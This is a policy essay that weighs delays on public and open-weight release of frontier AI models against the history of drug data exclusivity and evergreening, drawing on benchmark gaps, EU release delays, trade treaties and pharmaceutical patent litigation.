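How far behind a model appears also depends heavily on the skill tested. Raschka's method puts the original Kimi K3 only 95 days behind at release, but British and American testers found it far behind in hacking. The gap can differ even between two hacking tests. Z.ai's GLM-5.3 roughly matched Anthropic's Mythos 5 on CyberGym, which tests whether a model can find flaws (84.5 percent to 83.8), but scored well below it on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can exploit them (54.4 percent to 78.0).

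It is also not obvious that the gap is closing. AISI's estimate fell by two or three months between 2025 and 2026, but the estimates of general ability in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* rose slightly, from an average of three months in October 2025 to four in May 2026. Comparisons over several years are especially unreliable. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) warn against using a single set of tests for all models, since every test belongs to a particular period. Models from different years may all fail a hard test or all pass an easy one, and then the test can't show which is ahead.

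All these figures are probably too low for a public-release delay, because the delay would start when a developer finishes a model, while Raschka starts counting when a model reaches the public. Ergo matched Fable 5, which came out on 9 June, two months after Anthropic revealed an early version, Mythos. If Mythos was already as capable as Fable 5, Ergo was nearly eight months behind rather than six. Other labs' private models may have been even further ahead.

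### Whether a few months are worth having

Some critics think restricting models has become pointless. In June, the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, warned about AI and cyberattacks. In *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, Uren (2026) took the warning to mean that governments could no longer keep these capabilities from malicious users.

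A more careful version of the argument is that restriction can gain a few months but no more. Developers broadly know how to train advanced models, and once one lab shows that something is possible, the others know what to aim for. This seems right, and the record of 2026 supports it. But people who argue this way often want governments to use those months for defence, which is close to what Toner recommends. They disagree with supporters of a delay mainly about whether to expect more than a few months.

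The months of delay can be useful. According to Fasano and colleagues, selected defenders used Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software before attackers had a comparable model. That is the number of flaws found, not repairs installed, and open models are making the wait for repairs more dangerous. In October, Epoch AI researchers gave the open model GLM-5.3 security fixes for Firefox that Mozilla had published but not yet delivered to users. The model turned them into working attacks on six Firefox releases, at about $1,000 each.

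Events since GLM-5.3's release give mixed evidence about how much the head start mattered. Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, argued in the autumn that the world would have been more or less fine if Mythos had leaked in April. More than a month after GLM-5.3's weights were published, there was little public evidence of new harm. A wave of critical flaws in widely used software and several reported hacks followed, which some people called "Black October". In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) largely stood by his argument, but he was nervous about it and no longer sure that "fine" was the right word.

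Lambert's comparison has a problem even without the events of October, because defenders had already been making repairs with Mythos Preview for months when GLM-5.3 arrived. A quiet September is therefore weak evidence about what would have happened in April, when they had hardly started. The October flaws are also hard to interpret, because a disclosure means both that a flaw existed and that somebody has found it and can fix it. The head start probably prevented some attacks, but nobody can say how many.

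For hacking, the measured gaps suggest that a delay much longer than six months would add very little.

### Delays confined to one territory

Europe has sometimes had late access to AI models. GovAI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* studied 375 releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. The companies delayed or withheld 11 percent of the models in the European Union and 7 percent in Britain, relative to the United States. Meta delayed or withheld the largest share of its models, about 26 percent in the EU and 15 percent in Britain.

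No law required the companies to wait for a set period. GovAI used public sources to find the most likely cause of each of the 68 delays and non-releases, and tentatively attributed 56 mainly to regulation. Data protection law was the biggest obstacle, especially its application to training on personal data. There were more problems with image, audio and video features than with text. The delays became rarer over time, perhaps because regulators clarified the rules and companies got better at following them. The study found no strong evidence that the EU's AI Act had caused any delays or non-releases, though most of the period studied came before the relevant parts of the Act applied.

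So a large market can keep a hosted product out for a while, much as a drug regulator can, but not completely. In the EU's most notable delay, Claude 3 Opus reached European users of Anthropic's website 71 days late, at a time when it was the highest-ranked model in the world. European software developers, however, could build products with the model from the same day Americans could, and a determined person in the EU could have used one of those products.

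The bigger problem for a safety delay is that attackers can work from anywhere. If France delayed a model that was already on sale in the United States, French hospitals would go without it while criminals abroad could use it to attack them. Delaying a generic drug in France doesn't create this risk, because nobody can harm French patients by taking the drug abroad. A country acting alone would do better to delay models that its own companies would be the first to release, because nobody else would have them yet.

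The United States is in the best position to impose such a delay, because its companies usually lead. Its decisions also apply to people who had no part in them. GovAI found no late public releases in Europe in the first five months of 2026, but in June the American export controls ended access to Fable 5 for Europeans and everyone else. GovAI thinks American security concerns may now limit European access more than European regulation does.

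### A limit that follows Chinese models

In July 2026, talks in the United States covered whether to let American developers publish open models up to the level of the best Chinese ones. Ergo illustrates the case for this. Suppose Congress had banned the release of open weights at each level of ability until one year after the first closed model reached that level. Fable 5 reached Ergo's level on 9 June 2026, so Amazon would have had to wait until June 2027 to release Ergo's weights. Yet anyone could download a more capable Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, from 4 November 2026. For the last seven months of the delay, the law would have held back an American company without keeping the capability from anyone.

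With the moving limit, Amazon could have published Ergo in December as it did. The delay would last only as long as it might help, and no one would have to predict when a foreign lab would catch up. The moving limit would also answer the objection that American rules give the market for open models to China.

However, the limit would rarely have any effect. Chinese open models were about three months ahead of American ones in early December, so it wouldn't have affected Ergo or any weaker American model. It would matter mainly if a leading American lab wanted to publish a much stronger model than usual, which might give everyone a capability months early. The limit could be a useful safeguard against that, but it wouldn't affect the next strong model from Z.ai or Moonshot.

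Choosing the test would also be hard. GLM-5.3 scores slightly higher than Mythos 5 on CyberGym, so if officials used that test, Anthropic could lawfully publish the weights of Mythos 5. If they used ExploitBench, Mythos 5 would be far over the limit. Averaging many tests might hide a large difference in biology, where a mistake could be worst. A safer rule would require a foreign match in each dangerous capability and count only foreign models whose weights are already public.

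Evaluators should be able to assess foreign models quickly enough. AISI and its American counterpart CAISI published a preliminary assessment of Kimi K3's hacking ability within eleven days of its launch, before the weights were due for release. A law would still need a fixed end date, or American developers could have to wait indefinitely if Chinese companies stopped publishing their best models. The delay could end after six months or when a comparable foreign model became available, whichever came first.

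### Agreement between governments

The other remedy is for several governments to adopt the same delay. Drug exclusivity spread this way. The TRIPS agreement left open how long governments must protect test data, so the United States wrote specific periods into its trade agreements. Jordan adopted five years of data exclusivity around the time it signed such an agreement in 2000. Guatemala agreed to at least five years under the Central American trade agreement, which took effect there in 2006.

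Oxfam, which campaigns against these rules, examined 103 medicines launched in Jordan since 2001 without a patent there. It reported in 2007 that at least 79 percent had no generic competitor because of data exclusivity. It also found that medicine prices had risen by 20 percent since 2001, though that figure doesn't separate the effect of exclusivity from other causes. In Guatemala, Ellen Shaffer and Joseph Brenner found in 2009 that the new rules had removed some generics from the market and kept others out. A few drugs would face generic competition in the United States before they did in Guatemala.

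That last result is possible because the period starts when a drug is approved in Guatemala, which may be years after it was approved in the United States. An AI agreement could avoid this by using one start date everywhere, such as the day the developer first offers the model in any country. Otherwise the countries that got a model last would also get the open version last.

The evidence from Jordan and Guatemala shows that a treaty can make a fixed period work in countries that had little reason to want one. But both accepted it as part of a trade deal with a much larger partner, and both already had a regulator to enforce it. The United States has much less power over China than it had over either country. Refusing drug exclusivity also mostly affects a country's own market, whereas a single country that publishes powerful models can supply the whole world.

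An AI agreement might at least not need many members. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) cites one count in which the United States produced 59 significant AI models in 2025, China 35, and France and Britain one each. For now, an agreement between the United States and China would cover nearly all significant models.

Equal delays would burden China more than the United States. Chinese companies publish most of the best open models, while the leading American labs sell hosted access, so a six-month open-weight delay in both countries would hold back China's companies and protect America's from cheaper competition. Hedlin recognises this and argues that the United States should build strong open models of its own before proposing common rules. Both governments would then give something up, and China would have less reason to see the proposal as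 an attempt to cripple its industry.

Hedlin wants the US government to promise tens of billions of dollars to American developers whose open models meet set standards of performance and safety. The plan would also share safety methods with China, as the United States once shared nuclear safety technology with the Soviet Union. This might make an agreement more likely, but if the talks failed, two countries would be publishing frontier models instead of one. The plan also depends on finding safeguards for open models that users can't easily remove, and nobody has reliable ones yet.

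An open-weight delay would be easier to check than most AI rules, because a company can't publish a model to the world in secret. A public-release delay is harder to check, since a government could let its own agencies or favoured companies use a model it had promised to hold back. Even with open weights, the other side would only learn of a breach once people could download the model, when the delay would already be over for everyone.

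## How drug companies extended their exclusivity

New American drugs typically have no generic version until long after their five years of exclusivity end, mainly because of patents. Companies prolong a drug's protection through later patents, extra exclusivity periods or small changes to the product, a practice critics call evergreening. The distinction between exclusivity and patents matters here because an AI delay would copy only exclusivity.

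### Disputes over what counts as a new drug

The FDA grants the five years of exclusivity only to a drug whose "active moiety" it has never approved before. The active moiety is roughly the part of the molecule responsible for the drug's effect. To identify it, the FDA ignores any part that makes the molecule a salt or an ester, two common ways of changing a drug's form. If an approved drug already contains the remaining part, the product can get three years at most. Without this rule, a company could get another five years by selling an old drug as a different salt.

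Vyvanse, a drug for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder, tested this rule. The Vyvanse molecule is inactive until the body splits it into an amino acid and dextroamphetamine, a stimulant that the FDA had approved decades earlier. In January 2009 the generic maker Actavis applied to sell a copy, arguing that dextroamphetamine was the active moiety and that Vyvanse was therefore not new. The FDA refused the application because a non-ester covalent bond joins the two parts of Vyvanse, and the agency's regulation counts such a molecule as a single moiety, according to the decision quoted by the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia. The D.C. Circuit (2010), a federal appeals court, upheld the refusal.

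A test based on chemical bonds is easy to apply, and it spares the FDA from judging how much better a new product is. But it lets a company get a new five-year exclusivity period for an old stimulant by attaching something to it with the right kind of bond. Vyvanse's developers meant it to be harder to misuse than plain dextroamphetamine. That may well deserve a reward, but the test would have given them the same five years if Vyvanse had been no better.

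The ruling mattered less than either side probably expected. Fierce Pharma's *Court rebuffs Actavis on Vyvanse* reported that Vyvanse had sales of about $505 million in the year before the ruling, and that the exclusivity kept rivals from applying until February 2012. But the drug also had two patents running until June 2023, as Karst (2009) noted in *Actavis Sues FDA Over VYVANSE Exclusivity; Action Challenges FDA’s NCE Exclusivity Policies*. American generics arrived in August 2023, more than eleven years after the exclusivity had ended.

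The FDA approved Vascepa, a purified fish-oil drug, in July 2012. In February 2014 it decided to give the drug only three years of exclusivity instead of five, because Vascepa's active moiety was also in Lovaza, an older drug made from a mixture of fish oils (FDA Law Blog). Vascepa's maker, Amarin, sued the FDA, arguing that the agency had approved Lovaza's mixture, not each substance in it. A federal judge agreed in May 2015. Covington (2015), Amarin's law firm, called this the first known successful challenge to a denial of five-year exclusivity since the law passed in 1984.

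The FDA granted Amarin five years of exclusivity for Vascepa on 31 May 2016 (Karst, 2016, *It's Finally Here! FDA's VASCEPA Exclusivity Determination on Remand*). The five years ran from the drug's original approval, so Amarin had spent almost four of them without knowing whether it had exclusivity. The next company with a drug purified from a mixture couldn't be sure of getting it either, because the FDA had cited "multiple factors unique to the matter" (Troutman, 2016).

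*Catalyst v. Becerra* was about what an exclusivity period covers. In November 2018 the FDA approved Catalyst's drug Firdapse for adults with Lambert-Eaton syndrome, a rare muscle-weakening disorder, and gave it the seven years of exclusivity for rare-disease drugs. Six months later the FDA approved the same active ingredient from a small company called Jacobus for children with the disorder. Jacobus charged less, and doctors could prescribe its version to adults. Catalyst sued the FDA. The statute forbids approving the same drug for the "same disease or condition" during the exclusivity period, and the FDA took that phrase to mean the same approved use. In September 2021 a federal appeals court ruled that the phrase covered everyone with the disease, including patients for whom Catalyst had no approval.

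The ruling made Catalyst's seven years of exclusivity much more valuable without lengthening them. In January 2023 the FDA said it would follow the ruling for Firdapse but keep applying its own interpretation to other drugs. A fixed period therefore still led to disputes, even though nobody contested its length.

### Later patents on the same drug

After the main patent on the active ingredient, a company can obtain secondary patents on a way of making the drug, a formulation, a device for injecting it or a disease it treats. Each has its own 20-year term, so one filed eight years after the main patent can expire eight years later. (An exception is a continuation, which reuses the text of an earlier application and expires with it. Continuations make a portfolio thicker without making it longer.)

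The best-known case is Humira, AbbVie's drug for rheumatoid arthritis and several other diseases. AbbVie obtained more than 100 American patents related to it.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| December 2002 | The FDA approves Humira |
| December 2014 | The 12-year exclusivity for biologics ends |
| September 2016 | The FDA approves the first biosimilar, from Amgen |
| December 2016 | The main patent expires |
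| October 2018 | Biosimilars go on sale in Europe |
| January 2023 | Amgen's biosimilar goes on sale in the United States |

Humira faced no competing versions in the United States for 20 years. Statutory exclusivity covered the first 12 years, and the main patent covered another two. The last six came from secondary patents and from settlements in which AbbVie allowed rivals to start selling their versions on agreed dates in 2023. Health plans and other buyers sued, arguing that holding so many patents was itself an illegal monopoly. A federal appeals court rejected the argument in 2022 because the law doesn't limit how many patents a company may hold.

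Many weak patents can protect a drug better than one strong patent. Suppose a biosimilar maker has an 80 percent chance of defeating any single patent. If it has to defeat seven, and the outcomes are independent, its chance of defeating them all is 0.8^7, or 21 percent. With 20 patents, it is about 1 percent. Real outcomes aren't independent, because similar patents tend to fail for the same reason, so the challenger's chances are better than these figures suggest. But it still has to pay to challenge each patent. *Unveiling the Patent Landscape of Biologic Drugs* (Frakes and Wasserman, 2026) reports that companies assert more than 20 patents in the average lawsuit over a biologic, and that a legal opinion on one patent can cost over $100,000.

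### Switching patients to a new version

A company can also let a drug's patent expire on time but first move nearly all patients to a newer version. Forest Laboratories sold Namenda, a twice-daily tablet for Alzheimer's disease, and expected generics in July 2015. In 2013 it launched Namenda XR, a once-daily capsule with patents lasting until 2029. In February 2014 it announced it would stop selling the tablet that August, almost a year before the generics were due.

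The plan depended on state laws that let a pharmacist replace a brand-name drug with a generic without asking the doctor, but generally only if the dose and form are the same. A pharmacist couldn't substitute a generic twice-daily tablet for a once-daily capsule. Patients who had moved to the capsule would need a new prescription to move back, and families and doctors are reluctant to change an Alzheimer's patient's medicine twice.

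New York's attorney general sued, and in December 2014 a judge ordered the company to keep selling the tablet. An appeals court agreed the following May. Important evidence came from Forest's own forecast that only about 30 percent of patients would switch if they had a choice. The courts objected to the company withdrawing the old version, but not to it launching the new one. A company may still advertise the new version heavily while leaving the old one on sale.

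Many companies extend their exclusivity by selling new versions of existing drugs. The antidepressant citalopram is a mixture of two mirror-image molecules, and its maker later sold one of them as a separate drug, escitalopram. *Impact of evergreening on patients and health insurance* describes such a switch as a form of evergreening. It also includes the industry's reply that new versions help patients, for example by making it easier to keep taking the medicine. Vernaz's *Patented Drug Extension Strategies on Healthcare Spending* used pharmacy invoices from a Swiss canton and found that follow-on versions had kept their market share and raised total spending.

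*Approvals and Timing of New Formulations of Novel Drugs* followed 206 drugs that the FDA first approved as tablets or capsules between 1995 and 2010. By the end of 2021, a third had at least one new formulation. Drugs with very high sales were four times as likely to have one, while most measures of medical value made no difference. New formulations also became much rarer once a drug had a generic competitor.

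This is probably evidence that companies reformulate for money, but it doesn't show that the new versions were useless. A company has good reason to improve a drug that millions of people take, and after generics arrive, it would struggle to recover the cost of even a valuable improvement.

### Extra time for new uses and for studies in children

Congress created some extensions deliberately, such as the three years of exclusivity for a new use of a drug. This exclusivity covers only the new use, so a generic maker may still sell its copy for the old uses if it leaves the new one off the label. Lawyers call this a "skinny label".

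A company can also extend a drug's exclusivity by testing it in children at the FDA's request. The company gets six extra months on the drug's existing exclusivity periods, and the FDA also waits six months after its patents expire before approving copies. The drug doesn't have to work in children. On Hemphill and Sampat's assumptions, six months without generics would be worth about $160 million for a drug with $1 billion in annual sales, far more than the cost of almost any study in children.

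Studying drugs in children gives their doctors information they would otherwise lack, and companies that do it are accepting an offer from Congress. But the reward depends on how much the drug sells to adults, so a company has the strongest reason to study its best-selling drugs, whether or not many children need them.

Skinny labels became risky when companies patented new uses for their drugs. In *Skinny Labels' Importance for Drug Competition*, Carrier describes how Teva sold a generic heart drug, carvedilol, with a skinny label that left out GlaxoSmithKline's patented use for congestive heart failure. A jury still ordered Teva to pay $235 million for encouraging doctors to infringe the patent. A federal appeals court upheld the verdict, relying partly on press releases in which Teva called its product a generic version of the brand-name drug.

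The question then reached the Supreme Court in a case about Vascepa. In 2019 Amarin won approval for a second, much more common use of the drug, reducing the risk of heart attacks and strokes, and obtained two patents on that use. Its rival Hikma had already defeated the patents on the first use, so in 2020 Hikma launched a generic for that use alone. Amarin sued because doctors were prescribing the generic for both uses. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Limits Patent Infringement Liability for “Skinny Label” Generic Drugs* (2026) reports that the Court ruled unanimously for Hikma in June 2026. A company is liable only if it takes active steps to encourage the patented use, and truthfully calling a product "generic Vascepa" is not such a step.

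The ruling should make skinny labels safer, but a lawyer quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Supreme Court Protects ‘Skinny Label’ Generic Drug Pathway* called it "pretty fact bound", so other kinds of marketing may still carry legal risk. The ruling may also make companies less willing to pay for trials of new uses if doctors can prescribe a cheap generic for a use that only Amarin paid to test.

### How a lawsuit delays a generic

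Brand-name companies list their patents in an FDA register called the Orange Book. For each listed patent, a generic maker must either wait for it to expire or declare that it is invalid or doesn't cover the copy. If the brand-name company sues within 45 days of such a challenge, the FDA generally can't approve the generic for 30 months, unless the court rules for the generic maker sooner. Carrier points out that the company gets this delay without having to persuade a judge to block the copy during the case.

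For a drug with a new active ingredient, the first challenge can come four years after approval. In these early cases, the law extends the stay until seven and a half years after approval. A company with five years of exclusivity and a doubtful patent can therefore usually get seven and a half years just by suing.

At first, companies could get several stays in a row by listing new patents after a generic maker had applied. GlaxoSmithKline did this with the antidepressant Paxil, and the stays added up to about 65 months. In 2003 Congress changed the law so that a patent listed after a generic maker has applied no longer triggers a stay against that application.

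Congress didn't stop companies from suing repeatedly. A company first wins a narrow patent, then files follow-on applications, called continuations, with nearly the same content and sues over the resulting patents one after another, according to BioSpace's account of an analysis led by University of Alabama law professor Sean Tu. Astellas has brought five rounds of lawsuits over Myrbetriq, a drug for overactive bladder, and seven of the nine original challengers have settled. Each round costs more than $6 million, according to an industry estimate. An executive at the generic maker Sandoz said that was about as much as developing the generic.

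Since a listed patent can trigger a stay, companies also had a reason to list patents that didn't belong in the register. Teva, which sells brand-name drugs as well as generics, had listed patents on parts of its ProAir asthma inhaler, such as the dose counter. The patents didn't claim the active ingredient, albuterol, which had been in use for decades. Amneal, which wanted to sell a generic inhaler, asked a court to order their removal. In *Teva v. Amneal* (2024), the federal appeals court for patent cases agreed that a listed patent must claim the drug itself, including its active ingredient. Teva could still sue over the dose counter, but without an automatic stay.

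### The reward for the first challenger

Challenging a patent benefits every generic maker, but the challenger pays for the lawsuit alone. To make up for this, the 1984 law gives the first company to file a challenge 180 days in which the FDA won't approve later challengers' copies. The company can charge much more during those months than it could with ten competitors, and it often makes most of its profit from a big drug in that time.

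The reward has encouraged companies to challenge patents, as Congress wanted. Hemphill and Sampat found that 22 percent of drugs approved in 1985–87 faced at least one challenge, compared with 55 percent of those approved in 2000–02. But the reward also gave brand-name companies a single opponent worth paying off, because the 180 days start only when the first challenger begins selling. If that company agreed to wait, later challengers could have to wait too. In 2003 Congress added rules that can take the reward away from a first challenger that delays, but the rules have gaps.

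### Paying the challenger to wait

Such payments make sense because a monopoly earns more than two competitors earn together. Suppose a brand-name drug makes $500 million a year on its own. If a generic enters, the brand makes $200 million and the generic $100 million. If the companies go to court and the patent has an even chance of surviving, the brand can expect $350 million a year (half of 500 plus half of 200) and the generic $50 million. If the brand instead pays the generic $80 million a year to stay away, it keeps $420 million. Any payment between $50 million and $150 million a year would leave both companies better off than going to court, but patients and insurers would lose their even chance of a cheaper drug.

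The leading case concerned AndroGel, a testosterone gel made by Solvay. In 2006 the generic maker later known as Actavis dropped its patent challenge and agreed to stay off the market until August 2015, about five and a half years before the patent expired. The FTC said Solvay had agreed to pay the generic maker between $19 million and $30 million a year for nine years. The companies said the money was for services, such as promoting AndroGel to doctors.

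Lower courts had accepted deals like this as long as the generic could enter by the time the patent expired. But in *FTC v. Actavis* (2013), the Supreme Court held by five votes to three that a large, unexplained payment can break competition law, and that its size may indicate how much the company doubts its own patent. The Court didn't ban the payments, so the FTC and private buyers still have to prove harm case by case.

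The ruling seems to have changed companies' behaviour. The FTC counted 40 settlements that might involve payment for delay in the 2012 fiscal year, and 14 in 2015. *U.S. Food and Drug Administration*, a review for emergency physicians, cites an often-repeated estimate that these deals cost $3.5 billion a year, but the estimate is older and is probably a poor guide to their present cost. Companies also learned to compensate challengers in other ways, for example by promising not to sell their own cheap version during the challenger's 180 days.

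### Refusing to sell samples

A generic maker has to buy the original drug to compare its own product with it. In 2015 Turing Pharmaceuticals acquired Daraprim, a drug for a parasitic infection, and raised the price from $17.50 to $750 a tablet. The drug was more than 60 years old and had no patents or exclusivity left. Turing protected it from competition by restricting who could buy it, so that generic makers couldn't get enough tablets for their tests. In 2022 a federal court found that this had illegally delayed competition and banned the company's founder, Martin Shkreli, from the drug industry for life.

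Other companies had a more plausible excuse for withholding samples. Thalidomide causes severe birth defects, so the FDA requires its maker, Celgene, to control distribution. Celgene cited safety when it refused to sell samples to a generic maker, although the FDA was willing to approve safe arrangements for testing. The CREATES Act of 2019 lets a generic maker sue to obtain samples on ordinary commercial terms. A court can order the sale and add a penalty of up to the revenue the company earned from the drug while it refused without a good reason. Without the penalty, an order to sell a few thousand tablets a year later would not deter a company whose drug earns millions of dollars a day.

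### How much time companies gained

Law professor Robin Feldman found that 78 percent of new patents and exclusivity periods in the Orange Book were for existing drugs, according to the systematic review *What is the impact of intellectual property rules on access to medicines?* This is one of the most quoted figures on evergreening, and it shows that companies keep adding protections to drugs they already sell. But the figure doesn't measure how much time they gained, and some of the result is unavoidable because in any year there are far more old drugs than new ones.

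A large number of patents can also be a misleading guide to how long a monopoly will last. The same review describes a study that found 108 patents related to the HIV drugs Norvir and Kaletra, enough to delay generics until at least 2028. But *One product, many patents* (Gupta, 2023) reports that the first generic of Kaletra arrived in December 2016.

Gupta studied 431 drugs with new active ingredients that the FDA approved between 1985 and 2010. On average, the first layer of protection ended 10.9 years after launch, and the last would have ended after 17.6 years. The first generic arrived after 13.1 years. Companies therefore got about 2.2 of the 6.7 extra years that the later layers could have given them, or about a third.

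Those 2.2 years don't isolate the effect of the secondary patents, because companies seek the most patents on their best-selling drugs, which generic makers are also keenest to copy. To estimate that effect, Gupta used the fact that some patent examiners grant applications much more readily than others. Whether a company gets a lenient examiner is largely luck, so it shouldn't be related to how attractive the drug is to rivals. In a sample of 267 drugs, each additional secondary patent delayed the first generic by 10.6 months. The average drug had 3.4 secondary patents, which implies a total delay of about three years.

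The 10.6-month figure is more convincing than the three-year one, because the multiplication behind the latter assumes that a fourth patent delays generics as much as a first, although their terms often overlap. The method also measures only borderline patents, which a strict examiner would have refused, and a stronger patent might well add a longer delay.

Durvasula and Ouellette's conclusion seems to contradict this. They studied small-molecule drugs, the ordinary chemical kind, approved between 1985 and 2014. The median drug approved in 1990 had one patent, while the median drug approved in 2014 had seven. Yet over the same period the average time without a generic stayed about the same, and if anything fell slightly. They call this an arms race, in which companies obtain more patents, generic makers challenge more of them, and neither side gains.

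Two drugs for lung diseases illustrate this. The FDA approved the asthma drug Singulair in 1998. It had a single patent, and the FDA approved a generic on the day the patent expired, 14 years later. The FDA approved Esbriet, which treats a disease that scars the lungs, in 2014. Esbriet eventually had 20 patents, which together would have protected it for almost 19 years, but its first generic went on sale after about eight.

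Esbriet shows that even a large number of patents may do little to protect a drug. Its 20 patents seem to have protected it for less time than the seven years of exclusivity it received for treating a rare disease. That exclusivity ended in October 2021, and a generic went on sale in May 2022. Esbriet is unusual, though, both because it treats a rare disease and because its active ingredient dated from the 1970s, so the company had to rely on weaker patents from the start.

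Gupta's result is compatible with the arms race. If each new patent adds ten months and more frequent challenges take ten months away, the average stays the same, but a drug whose company stopped adding patents would lose its protection sooner. A stable average therefore doesn't prove that secondary patents are harmless, because without them generics might be arriving earlier than they did in 1985.

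Another weakness is that Durvasula and Ouellette treat a monopoly as ending when the FDA approves a generic, even if sales start later. Their records show a first approval for Esbriet in 2019, three years before anyone sold a generic version. If settlements with late entry dates have become more common, patients may be waiting longer for generics without this measure reflecting the change.

The time without a generic also varied widely around the average. In the same data, 60 drugs had more than 20 years without a generic and 121 had less than seven. Durvasula and Ouellette estimate that the lawsuits cost roughly $2 billion to $4 billion a year, yet companies let nearly half of the listed patents lapse early rather than pay fees of at most $14,470 over a patent's life.

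### Biologics

The evidence against companies is stronger for biologics. The FDA's register of patents on biologics contains less than 4 percent of the relevant ones, so nobody had a full list. Frakes and Wasserman spent two years building a database that covers all 515 FDA-approved biologics, with a researcher reading the candidate patents by hand.

| | Biologics | Small-molecule drugs |
|---|---|---|
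| Average number of patents per drug | 22.8 | 3.8 |
| Share of drugs with more than 20 patents | 36% | Under 1% |
| Average time by which a patent outlasts the drug's first patent to expire | 12.8 years | 4.5 years |

The comparison is slightly unfair, because companies don't list manufacturing patents in the Orange Book. Without them, the average for biologics would fall to about 17, still more than four times as many. More than half of the patents on biologics are continuations. For almost a third, the company had to accept the same expiry date as an earlier patent because the patent office considered the two inventions too similar.

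Frakes and Wasserman also looked at the 20 biologics for which the FDA had approved a biosimilar. On average, these faced no competition for 18.6 years, compared with 13 to 14 years for small-molecule drugs. Part of this gap comes from regulation rather than patents. Some of the drugs date from the late 1980s and 1990s, and biosimilars had no short approval route until 2010. After that, the 12-year exclusivity guaranteed a long wait. But competition didn't quickly follow the end of the 12 years, and several biosimilars, including those of the cancer drugs Herceptin and Avastin, went on sale more than a year after approval, generally because of settlements. So patents probably delayed competition, but this sample is too small and too old to give a good estimate of how much.

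One explanation for the difference between the two kinds of drug is that patent challenges cost more and earn less when the copy is a biologic. *Dance of the Biologics* (Feldman and Schor, 2024) blames the 2010 law, which leaves much of the exchange of patent information to the companies. It proposes requiring companies to disclose all their patents on a biologic through the FDA.

Congress has considered a more direct limit. The Senate unanimously passed the Affordable Prescriptions for Patients Act in 2024, but it did not become law. The bill would in most cases stop a company from asserting more than 20 of its later patents against a biosimilar maker. Frakes and Wasserman estimate that the limit would affect only 13.7 percent of biologics. It may still be useful if those are the drugs with the highest sales, though defeating 20 patents instead of 60 would still be hard for a challenger.

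### The defence of later patents

Erika Lietzan, a law professor at the University of Missouri, objects to the concept of evergreening. A patent on a once-daily capsule doesn't extend the patent on the twice-daily tablet. When the tablet's patent expires, anyone may copy the tablet, and the capsule's patent covers only what the company added. Lietzan's side would say that if patients prefer the capsule, the company has made something worth paying for. In 2023 Lietzan and the economist Kristina Acri also complained that critics add up patent terms instead of checking when generics arrive. Gupta's figures and the case of Kaletra show they were right about this.

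Vascepa's second use supports the defence. Amarin ran a trial with more than 8,000 patients and found that the drug prevented heart attacks and strokes. Nobody would have paid for that trial without some hope of protection afterwards. Namenda is a good example against the defence, which depends on the old version staying on sale. Forest planned to withdraw that version because most patients would not have chosen the new one.

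Durvasula and Ouellette ran a broader test of the defence that later patents protect real improvements. If they do, drugs with more patents should have gained more new uses and reached more groups of patients, but the study found no clear relationship. Drugs with more patents did get more approvals for other changes, which are more likely to benefit the company than the patient. On average, a company's share price rose more when it received a secondary patent than when it received the first patent, although other inventors cited the secondary patents less.

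Gupta's results are more favorable to the companies in one respect. Drugs with more novel molecules got longer extensions, roughly as they would under a well-designed reward system. But the extensions led to very little new research. Gupta estimates that patients and insurers lost between $3.6 billion and $12.2 billion for each additional new drug, far more than a drug costs to develop.

The defence seems right about some patents, especially those on new uses backed by expensive trials, but not about the practice as a whole. It is least convincing for patents that the patent office considers near-duplicates. These add no years of protection and mainly make a challenge more expensive.

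### Which extensions came from the fixed period

No company in these cases extended a fixed five-, seven- or twelve-year period past its end date by argument alone. Companies and their rivals fought over whether a drug qualified, as with Vyvanse and Vascepa, and over what the period covered, as with Firdapse. The six months granted for studies in children did lengthen the periods, but Congress chose to offer that extension.

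Most of the extra years came from rights that companies could add to the fixed period. Humira's last six years came from patents and settlements. Forest used a new patent and the pharmacy rules. Solvay's payments would have had no purpose without a patent dispute to settle. Daraprim had neither a fixed period nor added rights, and its exclusivity came only from a company's control over who could buy it.

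The 30-month stay is harder to classify because Congress fixed its length, but a company triggers it by listing a patent and suing. Until 2003, a company could start another stay by listing another patent, which is how GlaxoSmithKline turned 30 months into 65. Companies could never extend the five years of exclusivity this way because that period starts only once, on a date the FDA sets.

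## How AI developers could avoid or challenge a delay

Drug companies spend heavily to keep their exclusivity, whereas an AI developer would want to shorten or avoid a public-release delay. The developer could argue that the rule doesn't cover its model, start the delay period as early as the wording allows, or ask a court to strike the rule down.

### Who would want a longer or shorter delay

Some of these interests are documented, such as the industry's push for a shorter American review. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* reports that both companies have warned Washington about powerful open-weight models, and that closed-model labs stand to benefit if officials scrutinise open ones more closely. Critics, including the Trump administration adviser David Sacks, say this could amount to regulatory capture, in which safety rules protect the largest companies from competitors.

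It is only an inference that Anthropic or OpenAI would lobby for a longer open-weight delay to protect its prices. Amodei's stated reason is that nobody can recall published weights, which is true whatever his motives. OpenAI publishes an open model, and its spokesperson told Axios that Chinese progress was "not an argument against openness".

Developers sometimes support limits on themselves. Anthropic has argued that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, according to Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*. In Massachusetts, it endorsed a version of a safety bill that required independent testing every six months, while OpenAI endorsed a milder version.

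If a delay covered only the strongest models, a company whose best model fell just below the threshold could keep selling while the leader waited. That company would probably want a strict delay with a threshold slightly above that model. This too is inference, but a legislature should expect lobbying over the threshold as well as the length of the delay.

Customers would generally want a short delay, and so would some outside experts. A critic quoted by the advocacy group Encode objects that barriers to release would lengthen the period when companies have advanced models that independent experts can't examine. This is a strong objection to a delay unless the law gives those experts early access.

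### Which models the rule covers

The simplest kind of rule lists the models it covers by name. The June order applied to "Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Model and Claude Fable 5 Model", and it had to list both names even though they belong to two versions of one model. A list of names works in an emergency, but officials can list only models they know about, and a developer could avoid the rule by releasing a slightly changed version under a new name.

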